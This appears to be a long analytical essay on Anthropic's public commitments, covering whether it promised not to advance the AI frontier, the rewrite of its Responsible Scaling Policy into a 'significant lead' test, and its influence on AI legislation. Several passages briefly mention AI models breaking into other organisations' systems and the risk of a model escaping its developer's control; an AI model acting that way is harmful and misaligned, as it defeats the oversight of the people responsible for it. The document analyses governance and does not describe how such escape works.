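Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on a later Anthropic model, repeats those words and says that Anthropic gave this impression around 2022, but that it was "not a hard public commitment". Moskovitz's original comment was reportedly taken down, so readers have to rely on others' quotations of it.

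The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the most detailed account, recalling a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. To stay relevant without speeding up the race, it would release only second-best models and wait for a competitor to move before catching up. He thought the first two public versions of Claude fitted this policy because both were weaker than GPT-4.

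Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in March 2024 that before he joined he had never had the impression that Anthropic would avoid advancing the state of the art. He had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work, and he pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the more explicit commitment. Other employees later told a critic that holding back had been their practical priority for a time but never a promise.

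Anthropic reportedly told investors in a pitch that the leading labs would soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Critics also asked how this fit with its plan to stay behind the frontier. Gwern answered that a lab can be far ahead of any newcomer while keeping its best model private. Others doubted that investors would give billions of dollars to a company that held back. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised even more after telling investors to think of their money as a donation.

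### Claude 3

The disagreement became public when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. In its announcement, Anthropic said the new model family "sets new industry benchmarks" and that Opus, the largest model, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". A comment on *Anthropic AI made the right call* compared these claims with the assurance Moskovitz remembered and accused Anthropic of misleading him.

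Whether Opus advanced the frontier depends on the benchmark and on which version of GPT-4 it is compared with. On GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions, Opus scored 50.4% and GPT-4 scored 35.7%. Guessing would score 25% on its four-option questions, so Opus was more than twice as far above chance as GPT-4. But *Claude doesn't want to die*, an article published on the day of the release, noted that Anthropic had used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched almost a year earlier. Where the article could compare them directly, OpenAI's newest version seemed to beat Claude 3. A commenter on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* also said that, apart from GPQA, Opus did not do much better than the original GPT-4 and did worse than the November 2023 version.

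The newer version is the right comparison for a rule about advancing the frontier, because the public could already use it. By that comparison, Claude 3 was roughly level with the best public model and did not clearly break the rule as Moskovitz remembered it. Its release is harder to reconcile with Gwern's account, in which Anthropic would release only second-best models, because Anthropic presented Opus as the best.

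Some people defended the release of Claude 3 by its effects. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that investors would expect OpenAI to have great power over prices if it alone had the clearly best model, whereas several comparable products would split investment between companies. *Was releasing Claude-3 net-negative* suggested that Claude 3 was not far enough ahead to change OpenAI's plans much. The first argument assumes that total investment stays about the same, but a second strong company might convince investors that the whole industry was worth more. Neither argument addresses the complaint that Anthropic let people believe something untrue about its plans.

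| Evidence | Type | What it restricted | How Claude 3 compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei to the Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Public recording | Models far bigger than rivals', and hype | Size unpublished; the announcement fits badly with avoiding hype |
| Anthropic's 2023 essay | Company's own text | Speeding up progress, and releases far ahead of the public frontier | Consistent, if the gap was small |
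| Moskovitz's account | Recollection, quoted by others | Launches that meaningfully advance the frontier | Depends on "meaningfully" |
| Gwern's account | Recollection of a 2022 conversation | Releasing anything except second-best models | Hard to reconcile |
| Hubinger's account | Recollection | No general rule against advancing the frontier | No conflict |

The public record does not show that Anthropic broke a written promise. The passages in the essay expressed a wish and described a past decision. The clearest mismatch is with Amodei's remark about hype, but that also only stated what Anthropic should do. However, Moskovitz and Gwern remembered similar assurances from separate conversations with Amodei, and others said they had heard the same from staff, so Anthropic's leaders probably gave several people the impression of a firmer policy than they had published. These recollections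 can't show whether Amodei meant to make a commitment, spoke loosely or later changed his mind, and they differ on whether the limit applied to every advance or only to meaningful ones.

Anthropic may well have changed its mind. One commenter theorized that it did intend to stay at the frontier without pushing it, but dropped the idea around the time ChatGPT intensified the race. It could have had good reasons, since holding Claude back does little to slow a race that others have already started. But Anthropic did not announce a change, and when commenters asked it to state its intentions after Claude 3 came out, they got no clear answer.

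In the 2022 interview, Amodei said a company's legal structure matters because it sets the expectations of investors, employees and the outside world, which the company should then meet "so no one is surprised by what you're doing". A dated note in 2023 saying that Anthropic would now release models at the frontier, and why, would have met that standard. It would also have let Moskovitz and anyone else who had relied on the earlier impression decide whether they still supported the company.

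## Anthropic's pause pledge and the "significant lead" test, 2023 to 2026

Some Anthropic employees answered the complaints about Claude 3 by pointing to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's real commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote that policy and dropped its pledge to pause. It now promises to hold back on its own only while it believes it has a "significant lead" over its rivals.

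### The pledge and its exceptions

The 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund quote the policy's exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. A rival that was only careless or ahead would not have met this test.

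Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider by no longer requiring an emergency or a bad actor. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and kept the pledge in the main text. The introduction to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, still described "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the introduction would have thought the pledge was unconditional.

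Anthropic could also rewrite a requirement at about the time it had to meet it. It made two such changes, both defensible. In its running notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons threat it was guarding against came mostly from large numbers of users.

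| Version | In force from | Anthropic's promise | What releases Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards lag behind capabilities | An "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | 15 October 2024 | The same | A rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | In one of them, no longer believing that it has a "significant lead" |
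| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April 2026 | The same, and "strongly consider pausing" in others | The same |

### What version 3.0 promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. For more dangerous models, it recommends much stronger security, enough to resist well-resourced attackers trying to steal model weights, but it writes of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

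The promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic owes a delay because it is ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model. This means one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or the balance of power.
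2. Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".
3. Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
4. Anthropic still believes that its lead is significant.

In that case Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make the argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It does not define "soon", "clear evidence" or "significant".

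The second and fourth conditions set different standards of proof. The promise needs clear evidence to start applying, but a change of belief is enough to end it. Suppose Anthropic is sure that its nearest rival is eight months behind, and starts a delay. Four months later, it hears a rumour that the rival has had a breakthrough. The rumour would not have been enough to start the delay, but if Anthropic believes it, the delay can end. A rule designed to hold the company back would have used the same standard for starting and ending a delay, or a stricter one for ending it.

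Anthropic also promises a delay in a second situation. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and will delay until it can. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that case.

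The appendix ends with a weaker commitment. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund think this commitment supports a "race to the top" and want other companies to adopt it.

The table sets these promises beside the two arguments for Anthropic's existence that depend most on its rivals.

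| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Replacement argument | Lead argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until risk is contained, while the lead is significant | Weak, because stopping would buy time | Strong |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | Match them, delaying if necessary | Weak, because a careful lab would take its place | Weak |
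| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay | Strong | Weak |

The promises fit the replacement argument well, because Anthropic restrains itself when a less careful lab would not take its place, but not when one might. The third situation is the most dangerous of the three and, by most accounts, the closest to the present.

### Who decides that the lead has gone

The appendix does not specify who judges whether the "significant lead" test is met. Under the policy's general rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy.

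Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals already create. Anthropic would probably need that argument if it went ahead with a dangerous model because it had lost its lead. It would also have to describe what it knew about its competitors and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

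Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. They can publish their disagreements but cannot order a delay. Anthropic could also lose a lead of a few weeks, and act on the loss, before the next report came out.

### Changes since February 2026

In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 2 April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. In its notes, Anthropic calls this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That is accurate, so the new sentence contains no commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

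Version 3.1 also changed Anthropic's test for whether AI can automate AI research, which the company uses to decide whether a model is highly capable. In February the test was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". From April Anthropic would accept either models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one, so if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

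Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 8 July, clarified that the doubling does not count if AI tools only keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that pace. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes a model less likely to count as highly capable, and so makes the lead test less likely to apply.

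Version 3.2, in April, strengthened the checks on Anthropic's judgement by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 weakened them by requiring that at least 200 employees, rather than everyone with regular clearance, see a fully unredacted Risk Report, though the rest still get a minimally redacted copy. Neither version changed the wording about the lead.

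More changes may follow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap included a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development, separate from the safeguards for particular models. That framework would be a natural place to define a "significant lead".

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main reason in version 3.0 was a collective action problem. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview at the time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic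 stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

This is the replacement argument applied to a pause instead of to the company's existence, and it is strongest for long pauses. A lab would probably lose its researchers or its influence during a three-year pause, but is unlikely to during a six-week one.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old pledge could have required that longer kind of pause. He has explained the change in the most detail, but he has a stake in the company because he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under the old policy, the next safeguards would probably have included protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting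 the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He noted that RAND had judged the highest level of security currently impossible.

He also argued that the pledge distorted Anthropic's own risk assessments. If declaring a threshold crossed could halt the company, everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not been crossed. Anthropic's notes from 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, support this worry. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The notes also show that Anthropic dropped the pledge when it was getting close to having consequences.

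Karnofsky also argued that a lab that paused as soon as it could not rule out danger would be acting long before it could convince anyone else of the danger. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that pausing alone in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help competitors recruit staff and raise money, though he allowed that it might be a good idea in other circumstances.

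Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first, then came round to it. They reasoned that a company that honoured the pledge would fall behind, while one that used the escape clause would be tempted to understate the risk its models added. They thought it better for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy unacceptably dangerous models, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, many of which were modelled on Anthropic's. They wanted more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

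These are good reasons for dropping a pledge to pause for as long as it takes, but less convincing ones for putting so little in its place. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to eight weeks whenever it could not show that a new model was safe, which would not have put it years behind. The new test also still creates a distorted incentive, because the company now has a reason to conclude that its models are not quite highly capable or that a rival might be close. This matters less because the test will rarely apply.

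Karnofsky described the promises about competitors as a way to signal intentions, with small benefits and drawbacks because Anthropic can see so little of what its competitors are doing. He also said he had a private document on when he thought a unilateral pause would be right, and that he might publish a version of it. Publishing it would tell readers more than the appendix does about what would make Anthropic stop.

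### Whether the old policy was binding

Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that Anthropic had presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as binding. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. When he asked them about the assurances people remembered from before Claude 3, they told him that those had been vague at most, but that the policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold Anthropic to it.

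Defenders reply that an escape clause was always there. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were "conditional in principle", but they also say that Anthropic gave many people the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. Karnofsky adds that the original idea never depended on companies pausing alone. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped to develop these policies, suggested that companies include some flexibility in case others rushed ahead.

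The reply is much better for version 2 than for version 1. During the debate over Claude 3 in March 2024, version 1 made an exception only for an extreme emergency, so an employee who said the policy bound Anthropic regardless of ordinary competition was describing the text correctly. Under version 2, from October 2024, the same statement left out something important.

Even with its wider exception, the pledge in version 2 was stronger than what replaced it, because it still applied when Anthropic did not know what its rivals were doing. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is about to build a dangerous model without proper safeguards, and has no way to find out. Under version 2 the pledge would have stood, because Anthropic could not have said that the rival was on track to do so, but under version 3.0 it owes no delay, because it lacks clear evidence that no rival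 is close. Labs hide most of what they are building, so Anthropic will usually lack this information.

METR also wanted any company that used its escape clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities, and to admit that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic kept part of this by promising to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from others. It does not promise to announce when it stops believing it has a lead.

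Habryka's more basic complaint was that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not made one. One Anthropic employee answered that the old policy had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later amend it was a separate question. A lab's critics find it hard to separate the two. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The company does not have to give any further notice or keep the old wording in force, so it could remove a condition the day before that condition would have applied.

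Other critics said that people had relied on the pledge when choosing jobs. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. Habryka described specifically what he was told but did not name the employees. At the least, Anthropic let its staff describe the policy in stronger terms than its leadership was prepared to act on.

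### What losing the lead does

Under its policy, Anthropic no longer has to delay, and can go faster, if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. Losing the lead also weakens the lead argument for Anthropic's existence, because a lab without a lead has no spare time to use for safety work. An expiry condition would instead require Anthropic to justify its frontier work again once it lost the lead.

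The rule has a sound rationale, since a pause is worth more when the lab is ahead. A pause by a lab that is behind does not delay the first highly capable model, and prevents only whatever extra harm the lab's own model might do.

But the same reasoning shows how much the case for the lab depends on its position. In the illustrative formula for a lab's net benefit, falling behind was enough to reduce the benefit to zero. A company that told the public "we no longer have a lead, so we will not delay" should also explain why it should still be at the frontier. The policy does not require this explanation, although the analysis of benefits required in some Risk Reports could include it.

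The influence argument may still hold for a company that is behind. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the "Race to the Top" is more powerful for the leading company but "still works to some extent" for others. For example, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, after which those companies often became more interested in the practice. This depends on Anthropic being an attractive employer, but probably not on it having the best model.

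Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi uses this admission to argue that a company has less reason to race for first if it can pull others towards better practices from second place. thezvi also thinks Anthropic's own practices are still far from adequate, so others gain less by copying them. This is a strong objection to being ahead but a weaker one to staying close to the frontier, because a company well behind it would find it harder to attract the recruits Amodei's method depends on.

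In the same essay, Amodei makes a promise that does not depend on what rivals do. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is clearer than Anthropic's 2023 essay, which left it uncertain whether the company itself would stop in a pessimistic scenario. But the promise does not specify what evidence Anthropic would look at, what finding would make it stop, or who would decide. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei holds the belief, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

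The promise also conflicts with the reasoning in version 3.0. Amodei's sentence implies that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, even if two rivals believed that it could. The collective action argument implies that Anthropic should continue in that case, because stopping alone would leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Anthropic should write down which of the two would prevail, because the answer would matter most in this case.

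### Whether a "significant lead" can be measured

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines models' results on many tests into a single score. The top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. If the chance of being overtaken were the same every week, a lab that reached the top would have about a 28% chance of still being there after three months and about an 8% chance after six. This suggests that Anthropic would rarely have had clear evidence that nobody else was close.

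The index can also turn a gap in scores into time. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so:

lead in weeks = gap in points ÷ points gained per year × 52

A 2-point gap then equals a lead of about seven weeks. This result depends heavily on the pace of progress. The last column below shows the same gaps in time if every lab's pace doubled, as it might once models count as highly capable.

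| Gap in points | At 10 points a year | At 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 weeks | 7 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 4 | 21 weeks | 14 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 7.5 | 39 weeks | 26 weeks | 13 weeks |

Whether a seven-week lead is significant depends on how long the missing safety work would take. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported a six-week postponement of early training on Anthropic's next model. A delay that long would use up most of a 2-point lead. Anthropic could define a significant lead as one longer than the safety work is expected to take, and publish its estimates of both.

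With an all-or-nothing test, a lab can also waste a short lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead, so even a small lead allows some precaution. Under the policy, Anthropic could decide that a seven-week lead was not significant and promise no delay, even though it could spend four of those weeks on testing and still finish first.

The conversion has several weaknesses. Each score is an estimate, so a gap of 2 points may be partly noise. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, while Anthropic's promise concerns models that labs have developed or soon will. A public index in 2022 would have missed the first Claude, which Anthropic had not released. The index also measures general ability, so a model could top it without being the best at automating AI research, the ability that matters under the policy.

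The lab behind may also move faster or slower than the frontier. A rival that can copy published methods might close a gap faster than the table suggests, and one short of chips might take much longer. If automation doubled only the leader's pace, a 2-point lead would grow to 9.5 points in six months, which the rival would need about 33 weeks to cover at its old pace. A long lead is therefore most likely to open just as the first highly capable model arrives. This is the best reason to think Anthropic's promise might one day apply, though the record since 2024 suggests it would not have applied so far.

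Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who worked with several labs could report whether the gap between their best internal models was longer than an agreed number of weeks, without revealing anything else about them. Someone other than Anthropic could then say whether its lead had gone. The labs would have to consent, and competition authorities might question rivals sharing such information.

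## The claim that a frontier lab can shape AI policy

A lab that has lost its lead can still argue that building frontier models gives it influence over rivals and governments. Amodei made this argument in November 2026. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's founders hoped to reduce the risk "for everyone in the industry", beyond their own models. He also said that "our theory of change remains the same today", according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). On its policy page, Anthropic writes that it has "a front-row seat" to the technology.

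The justification depends on the extra influence Anthropic gains by building frontier models, since a university or charity could have tried to shape policy without adding a competitor to the race. Three indicators can help measure influence: whether other labs copy Anthropic's practices, whether legislators adopt its proposals, and whether governments act on its warnings. Anthropic has had some success on all three, but it is harder to determine how much of that success depended on building frontier models.

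### Whether other labs copy its practices

Williams and Freund write that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which relies on a code of practice to spell out developers' duties.

Anthropic was not the only cause. METR helped develop the idea, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish frameworks of this kind. Some of the 11 would probably have written one then regardless of what Anthropic did. But Anthropic showed that a company could adopt such a policy and still compete. If a research institute had written the same document, AI companies could have dismissed it as unworkable.

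Anthropic therefore probably did need to be a frontier lab to set its example, but it only had to set it once. A case for staying at the frontier needs newer examples. The agreement by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators may be one, although both companies' models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, so OpenAI had its own reasons to agree.

The number of frameworks is also a poor measure of safety, because a company can copy the form and leave out anything burdensome. Companies that copied Anthropic's policy may also copy its decision to drop the pause pledge. A better test is whether other companies adopt the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way, and hoped that others would start. Because no others had, any later adoption will be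 easier to trace to Anthropic.

### Whether laws adopt its proposals

| Measure | What it would do | Anthropic's position | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Require precautions against catastrophes from the largest models | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Make developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents | Supported it | Law |
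| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Similar to SB 53 | Early doubts, then support | Law |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Similar to SB 53 | Supported it | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, US House, 2026 | Set federal standards and let the government halt dangerous models | Circulated its own draft, with weaker enforcement | Not passed |

Anthropic's clearest effect on a bill was to weaken California's SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise a developer for poor precautions before any harm had happened, and to drop a planned new regulator. Legislators accepted much of this. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain, but Newsom vetoed it.

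The company had a reason besides self-interest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because legislators may get rules wrong if they write them before the risks are clear. He says Anthropic saw this with its own policy, where requirements of little value could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. A company can fix a voluntary policy much more easily than a legislature can fix a law. This is a fair argument for flexible rules, but a weaker one for removing the power to act before harm occurs, a power that matters most when the harm could be irreversible.

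Anthropic then backed laws that require disclosure. Amodei says it helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad.

Researchers outside the labs did much of the groundwork for SB 53. Academics and the head of a think tank led the working group that Newsom set up after his veto. Anthropic responded to the group's draft report by noting that many of its recommendations matched Anthropic's existing practices, which served as a working example. As one of the companies the law would regulate, Anthropic could also tell legislators that it was able to comply. Only a frontier lab could have given that endorsement, and it probably helped, but the law might well have passed without it.

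### The draft bill of October 2026

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research automated enough to speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices.

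Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only when a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could halt a model.

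Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, objected that the judge would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the three state laws that Anthropic says it helped pass.

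Anthropic said in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* treats the draft as a contradiction of that statement. Strictly, the two conflict only if the draft is weak, and the best comparison is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Both would override state laws, but only the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials write and update standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group had already complained that an early version of the act did too little. Anthropic therefore offered less than a compromise that some safety advocates already found too weak.

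Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI viewed Anthropic's leaked draft bill more favorably. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. Bullock thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. He also saw a respectable reason to limit the government's emergency powers, which a president who disliked a particular lab could abuse. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

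Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill as a translation of its existing proposals, written because policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. That request is evidence that Anthropic has access to policymakers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces Cimino's reply, in which he also promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

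Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed that federal law set a minimum and that states be free to go further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would remain liable for harm they caused even if they followed the new rules. The change may owe something to Calvin, Bullock, Mowshowitz and others who don't build models. If so, the episode shows influence from outside the labs as clearly as anything in Anthropic's record shows influence from inside one.

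### Whether governments heed its warnings

Anthropic's best evidence that effective warnings about AI require a frontier lab is Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. A research institute could have predicted such a model but could not have shown one to officials. Amodei thinks the model removed any doubt that AI had become a matter of national security, and he welcomed an executive order from President Trump as a small step towards a greater role for government.

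However, Anthropic had to create the danger to demonstrate it. Governments would probably have seen similar evidence from another lab soon afterwards. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic's presence brought the warning forward by months, and may have done the same for the capability.

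The Trump administration did not always welcome Anthropic's views. In February 2026 it banned the company from Pentagon contracts after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports.

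Only a supplier could have taken Anthropic's stand, because a research institute has no contract to refuse. But the Pentagon did not give way, and within days OpenAI signed its own agreement, which it said contained similar limits. If those limits were as strict as Anthropic's, the refusal may have helped to establish a norm. If they were looser, the Pentagon replaced a stricter supplier with a more flexible one. In his June essay, Amodei asked for laws on the same subjects, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

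The dispute also showed how much power the government has over a frontier lab. Hashim thinks the October draft came from a company focused on protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it. If he is right, being at the frontier led Anthropic to ask for weaker powers than it might otherwise have sought. A think tank with no government contracts would have had less reason to worry about who might use those powers.

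On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington", so the accord was a small change of direction. An institute could not have signed it, though Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, did. The White House could probably have reached much the same agreement with the other five.

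The accord is voluntary. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its commitment. By that standard, the accord does not protect the public well enough to show that Anthropic's influence worked.

Scientists without a frontier lab can also get a hearing. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Yoshua Bengio, a university computer scientist, spoke before Altman, who said he largely agreed with him. Bengio had also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. He is among the most famous people in his field, so an ordinary institute could not expect the same treatment, but his fame does not come from running a frontier lab.

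An AI lab's warnings about AI can be more or less believable because the lab builds the technology. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, argued that Congress should listen because the warnings came from the builders. Brad Carson, a former congressman, had commented on a draft of Amodei's June essay, so he was already sympathetic. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his October 2025 accusation that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors. That accusation would be harder to make against an independent scientist who gave the same warning.

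### The November call for binding law

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on using new models to build their successors, and a power to block models whose safeguards had not kept pace. He paired it with tighter export controls, partly to answer Trump's argument that strict rules would let China catch up.

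A research institute could have proposed all five, but it could not have tried them out. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help improve later ones, and legislators could learn from the result. The trial will be of limited use to them because Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

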